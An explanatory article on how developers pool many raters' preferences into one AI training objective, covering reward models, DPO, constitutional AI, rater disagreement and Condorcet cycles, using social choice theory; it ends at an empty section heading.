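# Pooling many people's preferences into one AI objective: impossibility theorems and practical failures

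## How many people's judgements become one AI objective

Companies that build AI chatbots train them in two broad stages. First, a language model learns to predict text, mostly from the internet. Then the developer adjusts the model so that it tends to produce the kind of replies people want. This adjustment needs an objective, which is a measure that a computer can apply to any reply, millions of times over, and that ranks better replies above worse ones. Nobody knows how to write such a measure directly for open-ended conversation, so developers derive it from human judgements. These come from many people, who often disagree, so some procedure has to turn them into one objective. The question of which procedures do this acceptably is older than AI and belongs to social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences combine into collective decisions. Voting rules are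 the most familiar examples of such procedures.

Developers can turn people's judgements into an AI objective in two ways. In the first, people compare responses and a statistical model condenses the comparisons into a score. In the second, someone chooses a set of written principles and an AI model judges responses by them. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) ask how a developer using either method should combine people's input when they disagree. A company may well use both methods. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the training material, and Anthropic also trains its Claude models on a written constitution.

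### From comparisons to a reward model

The people who compare responses are raters (many papers call them annotators or labelers). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used about 40 contractors as raters to turn its text predictor GPT-3 into a model that follows instructions. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so some 33,000 prompts produced many comparisons. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most of the comparisons. The resulting data recorded which of two responses a particular rater preferred on a particular prompt, with different raters covering different prompts.

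Such a list is a sample from something larger, the pooled win probability. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y$ and $y'$, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write it as

$$P_x(y \succ y') = \Pr_i\,[\,y \succ_i y'\,],$$

the chance that a rater $i$, drawn at random from the population, prefers $y$ to $y'$. If 55 of 100 raters prefer $y$, the pooled win probability is 0.55.

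To get from these probabilities to an objective, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every response a single number, its score $r(x,y)$, and makes the chance of preferring one response to another depend on the two scores alone:

$$P_x(y \succ y') = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)} + e^{r(x,y')}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The S-shaped function $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores mean an even split, a gap of 1 means that 73% prefer the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 2 means that 88% do. Conversely, a 55% share corresponds to a gap of about 0.2, and a unanimous verdict corresponds to no finite gap, because $\sigma$ approaches 1 without reaching it. Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, so adding 10 to every score changes none of them. This is why Ouyang and colleagues had to fix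 the zero point by convention.

The reward model is a neural network that computes the score, typically the language model itself with a new final layer that puts out one number. Write $\theta$ for its adjustable parameters, and $y^+$ and $y^-$ for the preferred and the rejected response in a recorded comparison. Training looks for the $\theta$ that makes the logistic loss as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-)\big).$$

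The loss is the sum, over all comparisons, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the rater's verdict. A comparison adds 0.69 to the loss if the two responses have equal scores, 0.13 if the preferred response scores 2 higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores 2 lower.

This formula does not record who gave which verdict, because the letter $i$, which stood for the rater in the pooled win probability, has dropped out. If there are only two responses and raters split 55 to 45 between them, the loss is smallest at a gap of 0.2, which looks like a faint preference even though every rater may have held a firm view. With more responses, the fit must balance many such splits at once, and Halpern and colleagues show that it thereby applies a voting rule, whether or not the developer had one in mind. The usual justification for the procedure, which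 *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) restates, does not mention voting. It assumes that each response to a prompt has a fixed human-preference reward, unknown to the learner, and treats the comparisons as evidence about that reward. On that assumption a 55–45 split is a noisy measurement of one quantity, but if the raters want different things, it is a count of votes for each response.

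### From the reward model to the policy

The reward model only scores responses. The policy, which is the language model regarded as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, has to learn to produce high-scoring ones. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

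where the expectation runs over prompts $x$ and over responses $y$ that the policy $\pi$ itself generates. The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Its measure of drift, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and the old probability of a response; it is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily drift counts. (Halpern and colleagues write the weight as $1/\beta$, so a large $\beta$ in their paper means a light penalty.) Developers want the penalty because the reward model is accurate only for responses like those it has seen compared, and because without it the policy tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The usual way to optimise the objective is reinforcement learning, in which the policy generates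 responses, receives their scores and shifts towards what scored well. Hence the name of the whole procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

If the policy could take any form at all, the objective would have an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Training multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. If the starting model produces the two responses from the 55–45 example equally often, and their scores differ by 0.2, the trained policy gives the majority's response 55% of the time at $\beta = 1$, which matches the raters' split. The share rises to 88% at $\beta = 0.1$ and 98% at $\beta = 0.05$. So $\beta$, which engineers adjust to keep training stable, also determines how often the model gives the minority's preferred response. Halpern and colleagues similarly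 warn that when the penalty is light, a pooling error that looks minor in the scores can become large in the policy.

Rafailov and colleagues derived direct preference optimisation (DPO) by rearranging the exact solution to write the score of a response as $\beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. That term cancels because only score differences count in the Bradley-Terry model. Putting this expression into the logistic loss gives a loss on the policy itself, so the developer trains the language model directly on the raters' comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. DPO has become a standard alternative for models whose parameters are public, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026). It simplifies the computation but keeps the same comparisons and Bradley-Terry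 assumption, and it leaves the problem of raters who disagree unchanged.

### From principles to a judging model

In AI, a constitution is a written set of principles used to train or judge a model's behaviour. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method, which Anthropic used to make a chatbot less harmful without asking people which responses were harmful. In the first of the method's two phases, the model answers a provocative prompt, then criticises its answer against a principle and rewrites it, repeating this several times. The developer then trains a model on the rewritten answers.

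The second phase closely resembles training with human raters. The model produces two responses to a prompt, and a separate feedback model answers a multiple-choice question by choosing the one that better fits a given principle. One principle asks for the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. Bai and colleagues used the probability that the feedback model assigned to each option in place of a rater's verdict. As with human ratings, they then trained a reward model and used it for reinforcement learning. The constitution replaced human raters only for judging harmlessness. The training set combined 182,831 harmlessness comparisons made by the feedback model with 135,296 helpfulness comparisons made by people.

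Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles for this phase and drew one at random for each comparison. They found that this gave a more robust reward model than using one principle throughout. If principle $k$ leads the feedback model to prefer $y$ to $y'$ with probability $p_k$, then over many draws the reward model learns from the average of the 16 values $p_k$. Each principle therefore has equal weight, like one rater's vote among 16, and a concern that appears in two principles counts twice.

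In 2022, Bai and colleagues chose the principles themselves, ad hoc, and thought that a larger set of stakeholders should redo the choice. Halpern and colleagues treat a constitution as the result of aggregating principles, with further discretion to exercise whenever the principles conflict. The pooling therefore happens earlier in the process than it does with comparisons of responses. Anyone can read a page of principles and object to any of them, whereas outsiders can learn almost nothing about what a model is being trained towards from tens of thousands of private comparisons. But a short text settles few cases and leaves the rest to the feedback model's interpretation.

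Current documents are longer than the lists of 2022. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a text that explains its reasons and ranks its priorities. Claude uses this text to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, a public description of intended behaviour that the company trains its models towards and tests them against. Dozens of OpenAI employees have written parts of it, and OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company changed some passages after surveying over 1,000 people. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues for having such a document even for very capable models, because many questions about behaviour have no morally correct answer on which everyone can agree, and intelligence alone does not determine the trade-off. That seems right, and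 it means that even with a better feedback model, someone would still have to decide whose trade-offs the text should contain.

### Profiles, rules and a coherent target

Some basic terms from social choice theory apply to both routes. The options are what the group must choose among, here responses or principles. A profile lists every rater's preferences over the options. An aggregation rule takes any profile and returns one collective ranking, choice or score. It must work for any profile because a developer has to commit to a training procedure before knowing what the raters will prefer. Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* calls a rule that returns a full ranking a social welfare function and a rule that returns a single winner a social choice function.

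The choice of rule can decide the outcome. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 voters rank three options, and three well-known rules each put a different option first. One rule gives an option points for its place in each voter's ranking, another repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes, and the third builds its ranking from head-to-head majorities.

One candidate for the right answer is the Condorcet winner, an option that would win a majority vote against each other option. Some sets of individual preferences have no Condorcet winner.

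A ranking shows that a rater prefers one response to another, but not how much. Economists call information about order ordinal and information about strength cardinal. Pairwise comparisons are ordinal, which is easy to forget once a reward model has turned them into numerical scores. In the Bradley-Terry model, a large score gap means that raters would choose one response far more often than the other. The gap is larger when 99 of 100 raters slightly prefer a response than when 60 of 100 strongly prefer it.

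Pooling should produce a coherent target, meaning one ranking or score that can be defended as the group's. Any function that gives each response a number also ranks the responses without contradictions, so a reward model is consistent however badly it represents the people behind it. Defending its scores as the group's is harder, because the defence has to connect them to the profile through a rule whose properties the raters could accept, such as never overriding a unanimous preference. Ouyang and colleagues state that no system can be aligned to everyone's preferences at once, and that not everyone would endorse the trade-offs. A target can be coherent without agreement, but the losing raters still need a reason to regard the result as the group's.

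### An example with 100 raters

Suppose a user asks whether to accept a job offer. Response A gives a firm recommendation, response B sets out the considerations on both sides, and response C is a rambling version of B. Of 100 raters, 55 like a firm answer and rank A over B over C. The other 45 think that a chatbot should not make such decisions for people, and they rank B over C over A. These two groups are the whole profile, and the pairwise shares follow from it:

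| Comparison | Prefer the first | Prefer the second |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 45% |
| A against C | 55% | 45% |
| B against C | 100% | 0% |

Response A is the Condorcet winner, since it beats each rival by 55 to 45. If majorities should prevail, the model should be trained to answer like A. But every rater puts B first or second, while 45 of them put A last, below even the rambling answer, so B is the better choice if the aim is a response that the whole group can accept. There is no similar case for C, because all 100 raters prefer B to it. C still affects the case for B, because without C on the list, the 45 could show only that they prefer B to A, and the profile would be a plain 55–45 vote. It is not obvious that a response nobody ranks first should have that much influence on the choice between the other two.

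The three shares in the table are enough to reconstruct both groups' rankings, but not how strongly each group holds its preferences. The 45 may find A a little blunt or think it does real harm to people who take the advice, and the 55 may care a lot about firmness or hardly at all. The table would be the same in every case.

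## Disagreement and error among raters

A split like the 55 to 45 over the job offer may come from error or from a real difference in what people want, and the recorded comparisons do not show which. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes noise, which is unwanted variation that hides the true label, such as mistakes from lapses of attention, from signal, which is disagreement that arises because raters have to draw on their own beliefs and experience. If the split is noise, the developer should hire more raters and follow the majority. If it is signal, more raters will not settle it, and someone has to decide whose preference the model should serve.

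### One correct answer and fallible raters

The argument for following the majority goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published it in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a majority vote between two options. As *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets it out, the theorem rests on these premises:

1. One of the options is correct, whatever the voters think.
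2. Every voter picks the correct option with the same probability $p$, and $p$ is greater than ½.
3. Whether one voter is right is statistically independent of whether the others are.

It follows that the majority of an odd number $n$ of voters is right with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k},$$

which rises with $n$ and approaches 1. If eleven raters are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 75% of the time. Three such raters manage 65%, and 101 manage 98%. The formula is just as powerful in the other direction. If each rater is right only 40% of the time, a majority of eleven is right 25% of the time, and adding raters makes matters worse.

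Raters who never meet can still fail to be independent, because they read the same two responses under the same instructions. A fluent answer with a hidden error will mislead many of them at once. Suppose raters are right 70% of the time on three-quarters of prompts, and 30% of the time on the remaining quarter, where something misleads them. Their average accuracy is 60%. A majority vote of eleven raters is right only 71% of the time, and adding more raters can't raise that above 75%, because a larger panel is more likely to choose the wrong answer on the misleading prompts.

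Dietrich (2008) argues that no single notion of probability justifies both the competence premise and the independence premise. Over all prompts, raters may well be right more often than not, but their errors are correlated. For one prompt, with everything the raters share held fixed, their errors may be independent, but then nothing guarantees that they are competent. So even where a correct answer exists, a majority label deserves less confidence than Condorcet's formula implies.

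### Raters who want different things

On the other reading, the first premise fails. Neither the firm answer nor the balanced one is correct independently of what people want, so the 45 are not in error. Collecting more labels still reduces the standard error of the 55% figure, from about 5 percentage points with 100 raters to 0.5 with 10,000. By Condorcet's own formula with $p = 0.55$, it also makes the sample's majority more likely to match the population's, but that match is the only thing that approaches certainty.

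It is not always obvious whether a question has a correct answer. *Jury Theorems* points out that the question behind a political decision is often ambiguous. Voters in a presidential election, for example, may be judging who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences. "Which response is better?" is ambiguous in the same way, since one rater may judge accuracy while another judges which response they would like to receive.

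### Asking the same rater again

One label per comparison cannot separate the two readings, but a second label from the same rater helps. Suppose rater $i$ picks response $y$ with probability $p_i$ each time they judge a pair. Let $S$ be the chance that one rater gives the same verdict twice, and $D$ the chance that two randomly drawn raters agree. Then

$$S - D = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i),$$

because $S$ is the average of $p_i^2 + (1-p_i)^2$ over raters, while $D$ is the same expression evaluated at the average $p_i$. If raters are interchangeable instruments, the variance is zero, and people contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other. If 55 raters firmly want $y$ and 45 firmly do not, $S$ is 1 and $D$ is about 0.5.

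Persistent disagreement may reflect error rather than different preferences, since someone who has learned a false date will repeat the mistake. The second part of the test is therefore whether the disagreement follows identifiable groups or values. Even this is not conclusive, because communities can share factual errors. But a disagreement that is stable, follows people's values and concerns no checkable fact is hard to describe as noise.

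*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a retest in which ten people judged pairs of chatbot responses to their own queries, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. A rater with a settled preference who records the opposite one time in five would produce the overall figure, since $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. Ten people is a very small sample, but a slip rate near 20% would be large enough to make a group that unanimously preferred one response appear to split about 80 to 20.

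Other evidence suggests that indecision accounts for part of the disagreement. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reports that raters who went back and forth at least twice between two responses disagreed with others more often. But raters can also be consistent in their own judgments and still disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and no repeated score changed by more than one point. Yet their agreement with each other on similarity of meaning was only 0.33 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They were judging similarity, not stating preferences, so their disagreement need not reflect different values. They may have applied the scale differently.

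### What divides raters in practice

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of why raters disagree about responses. The researchers obtained the individual labels behind two preference datasets. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored the helpfulness of each response in about 12,000 pairs. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if raters preferred opposite responses and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. At least one rater on each side had a strong preference in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

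They then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted them by apparent cause. A pair could have several causes, and the table gives the main ones.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Two different styles of refusal | 20% | 0% |
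| Factual or other errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than rater error. How often raters disagreed does not establish this by itself, because if four raters shared a settled preference and each slipped one time in five, at least one would dissent on 59% of pairs. Their conclusion depends on the causes of disagreement, which they inferred from the texts without asking the raters again. A large difference in length between two responses does not show that length divided the raters. Their examples are still convincing. Some people who ask whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift will want a 53-word answer, and others will want one of 356 words.

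The main source on disagreement about values is *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), which dates from late 2023. The researchers recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the replies on a slider. Many of the conversations were steered towards values and controversies. In a survey beforehand, participants rated how important various qualities are in a model, on a scale of 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged 86 to 89, with fairly little spread. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26, so people disagreed even about whether value alignment matters.

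Each PRISM participant wrote their own prompts, which makes their ratings hard to compare. Kirk and colleagues therefore looked at clusters of near-identical prompts, such as one in which seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists. Personal differences in ratings persisted across these clusters. Model rankings also varied by population. One model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and another rose seven in Africa. Some of that may be chance, because random samples of 100 people also reshuffled the top ten. When the US sample's most popular model appeared beside three randomly chosen others, people chose it only 45% of the time, which could reflect different preferences or careless rating.

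In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people, nationally representative of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose among four responses. For most prompts, the researchers had written two of the responses to express contrasting values: traditional and secular, or personal autonomy and economic and physical security. A third was balanced, and the fourth was a model's default. In every country, the average participant was near the balanced position, but a substantial share leaned clearly towards each combination of values. Part of this spread must be noise, because each person's score averages at most about 14 choices across both dimensions, few enough that random choosing would also scatter people around the centre.

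The populations of the five countries therefore overlap a great deal, and nationality only roughly predicts what a given rater wants. Demographic categories may be no better. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters judged which of two actions was preferable in everyday scenarios, with ten raters per scenario. Every demographic group chose actions that express a given trait at about the same rate. This is a reason not to assume that disagreement follows age or gender, although groups with equal averages can still make opposite choices in particular scenarios.

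The responses raters choose from also limit how much disagreement anyone can measure. If all four responses to a bereaved user are secular, raters who would have liked a religious one can only choose among responses they care little about, and their choices will look like noise. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested 21 language models and found that in 60 to 80% of cases, four sampled responses included none that expressed traditional values, or none that stressed security. Asking a single model for four responses that represent diverse values raised the coverage of traditional values from 15% to 60%. The team used this method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, which is enough to show how opinion splits on a prompt but not to separate mistakes from settled views.

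### Where the first reading holds

Condorcet's premises are closest to true when a prompt has a checkable answer that ordinary raters can recognise, such as a sum, a date or whether a reply kept to a stated word limit. PRISM participants broadly agreed that models should be factual, which supports treating raters in these cases as answering the same question. When an error is hard to spot, the premise that each rater is more likely to be right than wrong fails, and one expert or automatic check helps more than ten extra raters.

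In other cases, error is a poor explanation for disagreement, and differing values are not always the cause either. A prompt with two plausible meanings divides raters who might agree completely if they knew which one the user intended, so the model should ask or cover both. Preferences about length and format are matters of taste. On religion or politics, the disagreement itself is mostly what needs to be measured. Detailed guidelines help less than one might hope, because raters who share a list of criteria can still weigh them differently. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) use a simplified model of peer review to estimate that nearly 16% of decisions at a large machine-learning conference would change if all reviewers combined their criterion scores into an overall rating in the same way.

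### What a reward model learns from split votes

Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model and, as Halpern and colleagues note, discard the split as noise. If the developer keeps every label and 55% favour $y$, the score gap is 0.2. If the developer instead asks eleven raters per pair and keeps only the majority choice, $y$ wins 63% of the time and the gap becomes 0.55. With panels of 101, $y$ wins 84% of the time and the gap is 1.7. For a factual question this is an improvement, since a larger panel justifies more confidence. For a question of taste, adding raters widens the gap even though nobody's preference has changed.

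Keeping every label was not enough to prevent this in the experiments of Zhang, Wang and colleagues. They trained Bradley-Terry reward models on either majority labels or all labels, then tested whether a small score gap identified the pairs that strongly divided raters. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.46 on MultiPref with majority labels and 0.44 with all labels. Another model, trained to predict helpfulness scores from aggregated labels, scored responses 1.57 points apart where raters agreed and 1.34 apart where they strongly disagreed. When the researchers had a reward model estimate a variance for each response as well as a mean, detection on MultiPref rose to 0.62, which is still weak, with no loss of accuracy in predicting individual preferences.

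*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) tackles the problem before training, with a statistical model that uses raters' backgrounds to filter out careless labels while keeping systematic disagreement between groups. On synthetic data, the model recovered the true labels better than traditional aggregation did. How well it works on real preferences will depend on whether the recorded backgrounds match what actually divides people. Any such method also needs individual labels, and the HelpSteer2 dataset was at first released with only average scores (*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, 2025).

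Replacing human raters with an AI judge does not remove the problem of disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave a language model a widely used judging prompt and tested it on MultiPref. It chose a winner in 73% of the pairs on which people agreed and 74% of the pairs on which they disagreed. When people disagreed over whether a model should answer a request or refuse it, the judge favoured the answer in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%.

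## Majority cycles and what a single score can represent

Even when raters make no mistakes and know exactly what they want, one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and another C to A. Condorcet described this problem in 1785, in the same book as his jury theorem. A reward model cannot represent such a cycle because it gives each response a single number, and numbers can always be put in order.

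### A contradiction between consistent raters

In the job-offer example, A is still the firm recommendation and B the balanced reply, but C is now a reply that asks about the user's circumstances before giving any advice. One third of the raters want a verdict or, failing that, some considerations to weigh, so they rank A over B over C. Another third think a chatbot should not make such decisions for people, so they rank B over C over A. The remaining third want the questions first but would take a plain answer over a long list of considerations, so they rank C over A over B.

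| Share of raters | Ranking | A over B? | B over C? | C over A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | A, B, C | yes | yes | no |
| One third | B, C, A | no | yes | yes |
| One third | C, A, B | yes | no | yes |

Two thirds of the raters prefer response A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This is a Condorcet cycle. There is no Condorcet winner, because whichever response the developer picks, two thirds of the raters prefer the same alternative.

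To agree with these majorities, a reward model would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A, which no three numbers can do. Giving the network more information about each response cannot help, since its output is still one number. The Bradley-Terry model shows how large the misfit is. It requires the gap between two scores to equal the log-odds of the majority, $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$. A two-thirds majority has odds of 2 to 1, so each gap around the loop should be $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. But the gaps cancel whatever the scores are:

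$$\big(r(A)-r(B)\big)+\big(r(B)-r(C)\big)+\big(r(C)-r(A)\big)=0, \qquad \text{whereas}\quad 3\log 2\approx 2.08.$$

If raters compare the three pairs equally often, the logistic loss is smallest when all three scores are equal. The reward model then predicts an even split on every pair, at an average loss of 0.693 per comparison. A model that could assign two-thirds probability to the majority choice in each pair would reach 0.637. Anyone who looked only at the fitted scores would conclude that the raters had no preference.

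The outcome is worse if the developer never asks about one of the pairs. Without the comparison of A and C, the reward model fits the remaining data perfectly by scoring A 0.69 above B and B 0.69 above C. It then predicts that 80% of raters prefer A to C, when only a third do. So the choice of which pairs to collect can determine which response wins. Political scientists know this problem from legislatures. Barbaro and Kurella (2025) point out in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* that cyclical majorities in theory give considerable power to whoever controls the order of the votes.

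### The right order and the right percentages

Suppose a reward model only has to give the higher score to the majority's choice in every pair. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if no pair is exactly tied, suitable scores exist exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle. A cycle rules them out, as shown above. Without a cycle, we can construct the scores. If we start from any response and keep moving to one that beats it, we never return to an earlier response, so we must eventually reach one that nothing beats. We give that response the highest score, set it aside, and repeat with the rest.

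Checking every set of three options is enough to detect a majority cycle, because every longer cycle contains a cycle of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C instead, then A, C and D form a cycle. The same argument can be repeated to reduce a cycle of any length to three options.

Matching the pooled win probabilities requires much more than ranking the responses in the right order. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) gives the condition for a model based on score differences: the log-odds (or whatever measure of preference the model uses) must sum to zero around every triple. Preferences can fail this condition without any majority cycle. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer A to C. The scores 2, 1 and 0 put the three responses in the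 right order. But if the first two percentages are right, the Bradley-Terry model requires 69% to prefer A to C. Fitted to equal numbers of comparisons, it predicts 57%, 57% and 63%, which are all wrong even though they match the majority preferences. These errors affect the policy's behaviour unless the penalty for drift is so light that only the top-scoring response counts.

### Why a large set of responses almost always contains a cycle

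Liu and colleagues also prove that cycles are close to inevitable in a certain model of how raters form their rankings. In this Luce model, each response has a positive weight. A rater fills first place by drawing a response with probability proportional to its weight, fills second place from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. All raters draw independently and from the same weights, which must stay within fixed bounds. With $m \ge 3$ raters and $n$ responses,

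$$\Pr(\text{some cycle}) \;\ge\; 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n},$$

where the positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the number of raters and on the bounds.

The proof is easiest to follow with three raters and equal weights, so that every ranking is equally likely. Three raters can rank three responses in $6^3 = 216$ ways, and 12 of these produce a cycle, a chance of 1 in 18. If we divide the $n$ responses into separate triples, cycles in different triples are independent in this model, so the chance that no triple contains a cycle is $(17/18)^{\lfloor n/3 \rfloor}$. The chance of at least one cycle is therefore at least 16% with nine responses, 44% with 30 and 99.7% with 300.

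The theorem depends on the number of responses growing. Some later papers cite it as if it were about the number of raters, but adding raters does not have the same effect. With equal weights, the chance of a cycle among three given responses rises from 5.6% with three raters to only about 9% with very many. With unequal weights, the chance falls towards zero as the number of raters grows. For example, if the weights are 3, 2 and 1, it is 3.3% with three raters and below 0.03% with 101.

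It falls because the Luce model contains the Bradley-Terry model. The chance that a rater places response $i$ above response $j$ is $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)$, where $\lambda_i$ and $\lambda_j$ are the responses' weights, which is the Bradley-Terry formula with scores $\log\lambda_i$ and $\log\lambda_j$. A reward model can therefore exactly represent the population that Liu and colleagues assume. The cycles in their theorem arise because a small panel's majorities differ by chance from those of the population. But in the example with three groups, the cycle remains however many raters the developer recruits, because the groups judge by different standards. No single set of weights describes such a population, so the theorem doesn't show how often lasting disagreement leads to a cycle.

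Liu and colleagues loosen the assumption in a related result about Condorcet winners. As the number of responses $n$ grows, the chance that one of them beats all the others goes to zero, even if a minority of raters have arbitrary rankings. With three raters, the chance falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. But the remaining majority must still share one set of weights, and the bounds on those weights make each new response a serious competitor to the old ones, even though most of the replies a language model could give to a prompt are not serious competitors.

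A cycle among hundreds of responses may also be harmless. It could involve three paraphrases that raters can hardly tell apart, or three mediocre answers. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses form a cycle while a fourth beats each of them with 51 to 53% of the vote. No reward model can match all of these majorities, but one that scores the fourth response highest still identifies the Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that in practice raters usually rank only a few responses and training stops before the policy has fully converged. However, a policy can produce any number of responses that no rater has compared.

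### How often cycles occur

Most of the evidence comes from elections. Van Deemen reviewed the observed cases in *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox* (2014) and still regarded the question as unsettled. There were real examples, though. *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2001) reports one from a poll on whom Danish voters wanted as prime minister.

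Barbaro and Kurella have since examined 253 national elections in 59 countries, using surveys in which people rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. They converted these ratings into rankings. No cycle prevented a Condorcet winner in the 212 parliamentary elections. A cycle did so in one of the 41 presidential elections, Peru in 2011, but this result disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented voters. Four elections had a Condorcet winner but also a cycle among the parties or candidates below it.

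Their explanation is that one or a few lines of conflict shape most people's political preferences. The simplest case is single-peaked preferences, in which the options lie along a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their ideal. Responses that differed only in length might fit this pattern. If every rater has an ideal length, the median rater's favourite beats every alternative, so there is no cycle at the top. The three-group example has no such line, because each response is somebody's last choice, whereas a response that lies between the other two can't be anyone's last choice.

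Outside national politics, Condorcet winners can be much rarer. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers a broader collection that includes sports results. In that collection, 86% of the cases had a Condorcet winner, but only 37% of the rankings of cities did. Ties account for part of the difference, because another 28% of the city rankings had an option that lost to no other but tied with at least one.

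It is unclear which of these cases chatbot responses resemble. Raters disagree about length, formatting, tone, refusals and values, often within a single pair, and this mixture is less orderly than the left-right divide in politics. The evidence from language models is indirect. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models. GPT-4 was a Condorcet winner among the selected models, although the votes violated stricter consistency conditions. But these votes compare models across many prompts, and the averaging could hide cycles among responses to a single prompt.

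Other studies show that cycles appear when criteria conflict, without showing how often human raters produce them:

- *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats metrics such as accuracy, running time and length of output as voters who choose between models. It reports at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. The search tried every trio from six metrics in each subject, which gave it many chances to find one.
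- *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) builds cycles deliberately, by judging one pair of responses on honesty, for example, and the next on helpfulness.
- *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) concerns the choices of language models themselves. A model can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A over repeated comparisons because it switches between several rankings, each of them coherent. A developer who replaces human raters with an AI judge may therefore meet cycles with only one judge.

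Measuring directly how often majorities among raters are cyclic would require many people to rank at least three responses to the same prompt. The five-country survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues had enough people, about 5,000 per prompt, but it recorded only each person's favourite of four responses. First choices can't reveal a cycle, because counting them only orders the responses by popularity. How often cycles occur is therefore still unknown, and the election results are weak grounds for assuming that they almost never do.

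### Choosing a distribution instead of a response

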